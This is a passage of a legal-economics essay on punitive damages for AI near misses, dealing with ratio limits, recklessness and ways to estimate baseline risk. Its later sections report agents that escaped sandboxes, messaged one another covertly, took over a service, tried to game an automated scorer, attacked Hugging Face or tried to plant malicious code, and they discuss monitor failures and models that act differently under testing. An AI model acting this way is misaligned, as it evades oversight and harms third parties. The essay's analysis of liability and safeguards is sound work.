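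Weil defines *CT* as the harm *expected* from the defendant's conduct but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done. The two amounts are very different if the near miss was unlikely. Suppose it had a 25 percent chance of happening and caused $100 million of harm. Dividing by the actual harm gives total punitive damages of $2.0 billion, but the developer had only a 25 percent chance of paying them, so its expected charge was $500 million. Dividing by the expected harm of $25 million gives total punitive damages of $8.0 billion and an expected charge of $2.0 billion, which is the charge Weil intends. But then our plaintiff receives $160 million, 80 times the compensatory damages, and the total exceeds the developer's $5 billion in assets.

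### Limits on the ratio

Since the 1990s, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that constitutional due process limits punitive damages. The leading case is *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). An Alabama doctor discovered that BMW had repainted parts of his new car before selling it and had not told him. The jury valued his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the award "grossly excessive" after considering how reprehensible BMW's conduct was, the ratio of the award to his actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct.

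The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in *Gore* was 500 to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to draw a precise line but noted that it had earlier called a ratio of more than 4 to 1 perhaps "close to the line". In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio will satisfy due process, and that an even lower ratio may be the limit when compensatory damages are substantial. It applied a presumption against the 145-to-1 award in that case, where compensatory damages were $1 million.

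By that standard, awards at 20 to 1 and 18 to 1 would probably fail, and 10 to 1 is just outside the usual range. The $4 million award is the safest. The $8 million award, at 4 to 1, has a better chance than the higher ratios, but a court could insist on a lower ratio because $2 million of compensation is substantial.

When the elasticities are equal, every plaintiff's ratio is *N* divided by *CT*. A limit of 9 to 1 therefore means that a developer can owe at most nine times the payable harm, however great the danger. In the running example, that maximum is $900 million. In Weil's drug trial, which did only $10 million of harm, it would be $90 million, whereas Weil would charge $2 billion. The limit most reduces what a developer owes when a very dangerous system happens to injure only a few people.

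Plaintiffs could argue for an exception. *Gore* allows higher ratios when a particularly egregious act causes little economic loss or when the injury is hard to detect. A near miss causes much less harm than the conduct risked, and an AI system that deceives its overseers may well go undetected. Sharkey (2024), in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*, argues more broadly that courts have been "blinded by proportionality" and neglect punitive damages as a way to make defendants bear the cost of widespread harm. This argument would support Weil's approach, but it also confirms that courts are far from adopting it, because it criticizes the rule they now apply.

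### Whose potential harm counts

The reference to "potential harm" in *Gore* looks more promising. It comes from *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award against a company whose scheme would have deprived the plaintiffs of royalty payments. The actual loss was small, but the Court compared the award with what the plaintiffs would have lost if the scheme had succeeded, a ratio of no more than 10 to 1. Weil writes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on injuries that did not happen, but *TXO* comes closer than that suggests, because the Court used such injuries to decide whether an award was too large.

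If the AI plaintiffs could count the expected catastrophe as potential harm, the ratio would no longer be a problem, because an award of $2.0 billion for $2.0 billion of expected harm is 1 to 1. But *TXO* concerned harm "likely to result" from the defendant's conduct, and a 1 percent chance is not likely. Also, the potential victims in *TXO* were the plaintiffs, whereas almost none of the people harmed by an AI catastrophe would be parties to the lawsuit.

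The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) makes that second difference a serious obstacle. The widow of a Marlboro smoker who died of lung cancer won about $800,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, but may consider the danger to others when deciding how reprehensible the conduct was. A comment on the case, also titled *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*, calls this distinction confusing and arguably contradictory.

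A jury could regard a developer's conduct as worse because it endangered millions of people, and award more for that reason, but it could not award 50 plaintiffs the total expected loss to those millions. If a court allowed only each plaintiff's own expected loss from the catastrophe, the catastrophe charge would be the $6 calculated earlier.

A plaintiff could try to distinguish *Philip Morris*. The Court reasoned in part that a defendant cannot defend itself against claims by people who are not in court. A cigarette company, for example, cannot question an absent smoker about what the smoker knew. But a catastrophe charge does not depend on the details of any absent victim's case, and the developer can contest the estimated probability at trial. The developer also has not yet injured the people outside the case, though this could help either side, since a court might find it even odder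 to punish a company for injuries that nobody has suffered.

State borders could also limit the award. In *Gore*, the Court held that Alabama could not punish BMW for conduct that was lawful in other states and had no effect on Alabama's residents. An award had to serve the state's interest in protecting its own consumers and economy. If a state with a tenth of the country's population could charge only for the risk to its own residents, the $2.0 billion would fall to $200 million, even before subtracting any baseline. The state where the developer trained and released its model would have a stronger claim to charge for the nationwide risk, because the conduct took place there. The Court left open whether a state may try to change unlawful conduct in other states.

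A $2.0 billion charge also compares unfavorably with civil penalties. It would be 2,000 times the $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 for breaking a safety framework, while the $2 million award against BMW was 1,000 times Alabama's maximum fine for deceptive trade practices.

### Recklessness

Before any of these limits apply, the plaintiff must show that the developer deserves punitive damages. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan quotes, allows them for outrageous conduct that comes from an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Weil described recklessness to Filan as roughly gross negligence, meaning conduct that even a normal unreasonable person would avoid and that has a lopsided balance of costs and benefits.

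In the running example, the advanced regime would have prevented expected harm worth 25 times its extra cost. If the developer's own staff had told it so, a jury could reasonably call the decision to skip that regime reckless. In the variant, the better regime would have prevented expected harm worth only about twice its extra cost. Skipping it was careless, but the expected harm did not obviously far outweigh the extra cost.

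A large increment therefore makes recklessness easier to prove, but it also makes the ratio harder to defend. In the variant, the $8 million award might satisfy the limit on ratios, but the plaintiff would struggle to show recklessness. With the comprehensive regime, the plaintiff has a better case for recklessness, but the ratio is 18 to 1.

The requirement also rewards developers for not investigating their risks. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A developer that never estimated its catastrophic risk would be harder to call reckless than one that estimated it at 1 percent and went ahead. Weil's *N* does not have this flaw because it includes dangers the developer should have known about, but a court would use *N* only if the plaintiff first proved recklessness.

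### What current law could carry

Existing law is best suited to the smallest increment in the table. Suppose a $2 million precaution would have cut the risk from 1 to 0.9 percent, and the developer knew it would prevent $200 million of expected harm but skipped it to save time. The decision looks reckless, the injury was physical, and a punitive award of $4 million would be only twice the compensatory damages. A jury could plausibly award that much if it treated the wider danger as a reason to condemn the developer rather than as harm to charge for. It might also award $1 million or $10 million, since that reasoning doesn't tie the award to the increment.

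Under current law, a court in a negligence case cannot charge a developer for residual risk unless the release itself was reckless. A developer that took reasonable care was not reckless, so it owes no punitive damages for the risk that remained. Strict liability would not change this, because it removes the need to prove carelessness only for compensatory damages.

A statute could remove some of these obstacles but not all of them.

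| Obstacle | What a legislature could do |
|---|---|
| Malice or recklessness | Drop the requirement for this kind of award |
| No agreed baseline | Define *N* as the risk above no deployment, or above reasonable care |
| Lack of fair notice | Publish the rule and the formula before any accident |
| Low comparable penalties | Authorize a civil penalty of similar size |
| Limits on one state's power | Act through Congress |
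| The ban on punishing for harm to strangers | Replace punitive damages with a charge owed to the public |

Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. A legislature could write an exception to the recklessness requirement for AI alone, but Weil sees no way for courts to do so without abandoning the requirement for all torts. Courts also have to wait for a case before they can announce a rule, and if AI advances very quickly, the first lawsuits might end too late to influence the decisions that matter.

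Weil told Filan that a statute might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. That is plausible for the size of the award, because the Court objected in *Gore* partly that nothing in the law had warned BMW of a multimillion-dollar penalty. But legislatures have usually authorized modest multiples. In *Gore*, the Court cited 65 English enactments between 1275 and 1753 that provided for double, treble or quadruple damages, and American antitrust law still uses treble damages. A statute authorizing 20 to 1 would depart from that tradition, and notice alone would not resolve the objection in *Philip Morris*.

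The charge might be easier to defend if it were paid to the public. Weil has suggested diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which would at least reduce the windfall to the plaintiffs. But if the award were still punitive damages in a private lawsuit, the developer could still object that it was paying for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A civil penalty sought by the state would be easier to defend, because the state can claim to act for the safety of all its residents. The near miss would then trigger the penalty but would not limit its size.

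Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a different statute, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that cause or "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses, and they would have to insure against that liability. Victims could not sue anyone else. Trout's category resembles Weil's near misses, but developers would pay for catastrophic risk through insurance premiums rather than punitive damages. Plaintiffs would therefore not need to prove recklessness or win a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

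A premium that matched the risk would cover everything the insurer might have to pay, including losses that care could not have prevented, so the baseline would be no deployment. With $200 billion of coverage, a premium equal to the expected loss would lead the developer to choose the comprehensive regime. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to any more care. But that much coverage would be hard to find, since by Weil's account policies usually stop at about $10 billion. At that limit, the premiums would be $100 million under the basic regime, $50 million under the advanced one and $10 million under the comprehensive one. The developer would then choose the advanced regime, which would total $100 million including safeguards, even though another $150 million would have prevented $800 million of expected harm.

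## Estimating the risk in a world that did not happen

An insurer would have to estimate the risk to set such a premium. A jury setting a catastrophe charge needs to estimate both the risk the developer created and the risk in the baseline world. The running example included both as assumptions. In a real case nobody can observe the baseline world, because the developer did something else, but researchers can sometimes build a small version of it.

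### The control group as a baseline

In a randomized trial, experimenters randomly assign participants to a treatment group or a control group. If the treatment is access to an AI model, the control group represents the baseline. The experimenters choose that baseline when they decide what the control group may use.

| What the control group may use | Baseline it represents |
|---|---|
| The internet, with AI models blocked | A world without modern AI |
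| The internet and rivals' models | No deployment by this developer, with rivals counted |
| The same model with the missing safeguard | Reasonable care |
| The same model with the safeguards most rivals use | Industry practice |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do potentially dangerous laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used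 AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was about 0.79 times the rate without it. But so few people succeeded that the 95 percent confidence interval is wide (0.24 to 2.62), and AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

Other results were more favorable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any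 single AI model, so the internet alone was a strong baseline.

If the ratio of 1.42 also applied to real attacks, and the same number of people attempted them, about 30 percent of successful attacks would not have succeeded without AI. The share would be 62 percent at the top of the interval, while at the bottom AI would make attacks less likely to succeed. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of a complete project. Today's models are also much more capable than those of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

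### Measuring a missing safeguard

The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so the trial compared unfiltered AI with no AI. That comparison is useful evidence for a no-deployment baseline. A plaintiff who says the developer should have used filters needs results from a third group that used the same models with the filters on.

As an invented example, suppose 6 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, 7 percent with filtered models and 10 percent with unfiltered ones. Releasing the unfiltered models adds 4 percentage points to the success rate compared with no deployment and 3 points compared with reasonable care. The missing filter would account for three in ten of the successes with unfiltered models.

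Detecting a difference that small would take many more participants. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent significance level. If a filter removed half of that increase, lowering the rate to 9.9 percent, detecting the filter's effect would take more than 1,100 people in each group. The increment over reasonable care is harder to measure than the increment over no deployment because it is smaller.

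Testing the safeguard on the model alone, without human participants, is usually cheaper. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published a study of this kind on open-weight models that work with proteins. The safeguard was to filter the data before training. AISI found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trained the model further.

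That last finding matters because the baseline has to include attackers' responses to the safeguard. Suppose filtering would reduce the running example's risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent if nobody tampered with the model. The increment would be $1.6 billion. If the attackers responsible for half the risk would retrain the model and fully restore its abilities, filtering would reduce the risk only to 0.6 percent. The increment would then be $800 million, so a test that left out retraining would double the charge.

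### Replaying an incident

After an accident, researchers can put the same model back into the same situation, change one condition and see whether it behaves differently. If an agent attacked someone in 20 of 100 ordinary replays but in only 5 of 100 with an extra safeguard, the safeguard would have prevented about three quarters of such attacks, which is a direct estimate of the probability of causation.

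An accident at AISI shows how such evidence could be used. In July 2026, the institute was testing the hacking abilities of several models when an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and flagged 19. Because the tests were permissive, these figures are a poor guide to how often the same models misbehave in ordinary use.

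In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published that October, AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. Researchers can use such an explanation to choose which condition to change in a replay. For example, if the agent might have mistaken a real project for part of the test, they could tell it that the project was real and unrelated to the test, and see whether it attacked less often.

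If Mythos 5 attacked just as often when told, a plaintiff could hardly win by arguing that the testers should have told it. Telling it would have cost almost nothing, so that precaution easily passes Grady's cost test, but it would not have prevented the attack. Researchers could also replay the incident with a newer model. If that model attacked less often, the result might help a plaintiff who argued for better training, provided that Anthropic could have trained Mythos 5 the same way at the time.

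A replay can mislead if the model recognizes it as a test. If the extra safeguard makes the test easier to recognize, and the model behaves better as a result, the replay will exaggerate the safeguard's effect and make the increment too large. A replay also measures only the chance of the accident that happened, not how often a similar failure would lead to a catastrophe, which is the probability the charge depends on.

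### The break-in at Hugging Face

A larger accident the same month shows how the three baselines would apply to a real case. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says the tests measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

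OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days, and they reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

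The known damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. The incident counts as a near miss in Weil's sense if a similar escape could plausibly have caused uninsurable harm. The outside researchers studied what the agents did and why, but they did not study how likely a much worse outcome had been.

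In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, but not of negligence. The state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant and the surrender of any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua. It can win all of these without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But the complaint faults OpenAI for much the same things a negligence plaintiff would.

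### No deployment means no such test

An internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the attack. A baseline in which OpenAI never released the prototype would therefore contain the same attack, and the increment would be zero. To measure the risk from the test, "no deployment" has to mean that OpenAI did not run it.

Even that leaves out part of what went wrong. OpenAI says it trained the agents that set up the July message system while earlier agents were already exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. If the July agents learned some of this behavior in training, canceling the July test would still have left OpenAI with a model inclined to do the same thing elsewhere. A plaintiff who wanted to hold OpenAI responsible for that danger would have to challenge the training as well.

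Tests are also partly meant to make models safer, since OpenAI uses their results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Suppose a test creates a 0.02 percent risk of the $200 billion catastrophe, but without the test the developer would choose weaker safeguards for a later release and create a 0.05 percent risk. Running the test then has an increment of −$60 million. The prototype was not meant for release, so OpenAI would have to show that testing it made some other model or use safer. Even then, a developer can run a worthwhile test carelessly.

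### The safeguards said to be missing

According to OpenAI, agents started leaving messages for one another in May, in an internal service meant to supply them with software. Some agents reached the internet, and one internal team noticed. In late June, agents took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call traced the activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI shut the service down on July 5, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

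The complaint's general allegations become more useful for setting a baseline when one compares them with this record.

| Safeguard said to be missing | Evidence that it would have helped | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A properly isolated test environment | The agents needed the internet to reach Hugging Face | They found a new way out soon after OpenAI's repairs |
| Close monitoring of the agents | OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe | Staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue |
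| A response to earlier warnings | Agents had already reached the internet in May and taken over an internal service in June | OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about before resuming |
| The models' usual safeguards | OpenAI had switched them off for the tests | With them on, the tests could not measure the models' full abilities |

Monitoring looks like the plaintiff's best choice. OpenAI already had the technology, and watching the agents would not have spoiled the test. California says OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack from Hugging Face, while OpenAI's report says the company itself detected suspicious activity on July 19. By either account, the attack had ended days earlier. But the alert in June suggests that a monitor might have worked without anyone stopping the test. The baseline should therefore combine monitoring with a rule about who must halt a test and when.

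Isolation is harder to assess. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The failure of the July repairs supports this view, but those repairs closed particular gaps in a service that still connected the agents to the outside. Their failure is weak evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had removed the connection altogether and supplied the software in advance.

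The outside investigation suggests another precaution, which is to check for impossible tasks before giving them to agents. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Removing those tasks might have prevented this attack with little effort. It would do much less to reduce the danger that a persistent model resorts to hacking whenever a real task turns out to be too hard, so the increment for this precaution would be smaller than the one for monitoring.

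The industry-practice baseline could favor OpenAI. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the problem "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Some of the company's critics have supplied evidence that other labs share the problem. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against five AI companies, describes unauthorized actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

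Still, a list of incidents does not show how careful each company was. Xinhua reports an allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators. If a rival had only 20 but ran a tenth as many tests, its rate would be about two and a half times as high. A court would need to know how many tests each company ran, how dangerous the models were and how hard each company looked for incidents. Without that information, Pusateri's statement shows that the problem is common, but not that OpenAI's precautions were normal.

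### When the ratio is easier to know than the risk

Experts who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on the fraction by which a safeguard would reduce it. Suppose that agents escape in 8 of every 100 large tests, and that tighter isolation would lower this to 2. One expert thinks an escape has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $200 billion catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 1 in a million. Both should agree that tighter isolation removes three quarters of the risk, because the chance that an escape leads to a catastrophe and the size of that catastrophe both cancel out of the ratio.

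Trials and replays are useful mainly because they can measure how often people finish a task or agents break a rule, even though nobody can run an experiment on the catastrophe itself. The risk ratio is enough to calculate the probability of causation, so it may show whether the developer's carelessness was the likely cause of an accident.

It does not settle the amount of the charge. In the example, isolation would have reduced the chance of an escape by 6 percentage points. The increment for one test is

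0.06 × 0.001 × $200 billion = $12 million

by the first expert's estimate and $12,000 by the second's. Using a no-test baseline instead would raise these figures only to $16 million and $16,000. The disagreement about catastrophes therefore matters far more here than the choice of baseline, although the law can at least settle the baseline in advance.

The ratio can mislead if the safeguard changes what kind of accident happens. Tighter isolation might stop less capable agents but let through the most capable ones. If the two remaining escapes are twice as dangerous as the average escape was before, isolation removes only half of the catastrophic risk, and the first expert's increment falls to $8 million. Counting escapes would not reveal this, so the tests would also have to record what the agents could do after escaping.

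### When experts disagree

A jury that hears both experts might want to average their probabilities. The simple average is about 1 in 2,000, which gives a charge of $6.0 million. The geometric mean, the square root of the two probabilities multiplied together, is about 1 in 32,000 and gives about $380,000. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the simple average is the correct choice for a charge based on expected harm, because a 50 percent chance of $12 million contributes $6 million however low the other expert's estimate is. But the simple average lets one very pessimistic witness determine almost the whole amount.

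Weil's rule that a jury may pick any number within the reasonable range does not help much when that range runs from $12,000 to $12 million. A court could narrow the range by asking each expert to break the estimate into steps, such as the agent escaping, seeking something dangerous and avoiding capture. The experts may agree on most of the steps, and test results may rule out some of their estimates for the rest.

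Experts can also agree and be wrong. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8 percent of participants would finish the central tasks with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study predicted 12 and 27 percent. In the trial, 5.2 percent finished with AI, which plainly contradicts the forecast of 27. The trial does not rule out the forecast ratio of AI to internet-only completion, because that ratio, 2.25, falls inside the trial's wide interval. This is some support for trusting experts more on ratios than on levels, though the trial was too small to show that the forecast ratio was right.

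Statements from a developer's own staff can be too vague to use as estimates. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees as warning of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon. The warning helps show what the company had heard, but "meaningful" could describe a 1 percent risk or a 20 percent one. To set a charge, a court would have to ask the employees what they meant.

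### Hindsight

The estimate has to use what the developer knew or should have known when it acted. An accident looks more likely after it has happened, and the jury hears about the missing safeguard only because something went wrong. American courts partly guard against hindsight by generally not letting plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, though they may allow them as evidence that a precaution was feasible. OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. A plaintiff could use those promises to show that such measures were possible, but not that OpenAI was careless to lack them in July.

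California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while one of the outside investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Both can be right if they are describing different things. After the events of May and June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that some agent would escape again, but much less reason to expect that 700 agents would cooperate in an attack lasting days. The risk attributed to OpenAI should reflect how likely each kind of escape appeared beforehand, including worse ones that never happened.

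The answer also depends on which decision the lawsuit treats as careless. OpenAI had little warning when it started the training in May, but when it resumed the tests on July 7, it already knew that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time how significant the messages between agents were. But other staff had seen the messages, so a court could find that the leaders should have known. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

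Later evidence can make a danger look smaller as well as larger. If a developer released an unfiltered model in June 2025, and the best forecasts at the time were 27 percent success with AI and 12 percent without, AI would have accounted for 56 percent of successes. The trial later found no increase in the main outcome, but the developer should not get credit for a result that nobody had when it released the model. By the same rule, a developer releasing a model now should take into account both the trial and how far models have advanced since.

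### Who holds the evidence

Most of the evidence for these estimates belongs to the developer. The threat of liability discourages developers from investigating or disclosing risks, which Ramakrishnan finds especially disturbing because society relies so heavily on them to discover those risks. For example, a replay showing that a cheap safeguard would have worked would give a plaintiff the evidence they need.

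The Hugging Face case gives some grounds for that worry. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents and refused to give investigators full details. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the outside researchers could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. This prevented the researchers from replaying the attack with the model that had done most of it, though locking away a dangerous model is a sensible precaution and may have had nothing to do with lawsuits. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the most serious incidents in depth and find out how training and deployment led the models to misbehave. Finding this out is harder without access to the model.

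OpenAI also gave the researchers more than a thousand transcripts and invited them back twice when they needed more data. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. A court should still be careful about treating a voluntary investigation as complete, especially since this one mostly covered a single week in July.

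Holding a developer responsible for what it should have known removes part of the reward for ignorance, but a jury still needs an estimate of the risk. A statute could supply a default. Suppose it set the risk at 1 percent for any developer that had not investigated. In the running example, the charge would then be $2.0 billion, measured against a baseline of no deployment. A developer that expected to find a risk of 0.5 percent would investigate and save $1.0 billion, while one that suspected 2 percent would save $2.0 billion by not investigating. Only a default above most developers' real risk would make the second developer investigate, and it would overcharge careful companies too small to afford the research.

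Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before any harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts given the power to make sure that developers investigate their risks properly. Courts could then use those investigations to estimate both the actual risk and the baseline. After an accident, inspectors with a legal right of access could also require the developer to keep a secure copy of the model that failed, so that they could test the missing safeguard on it.
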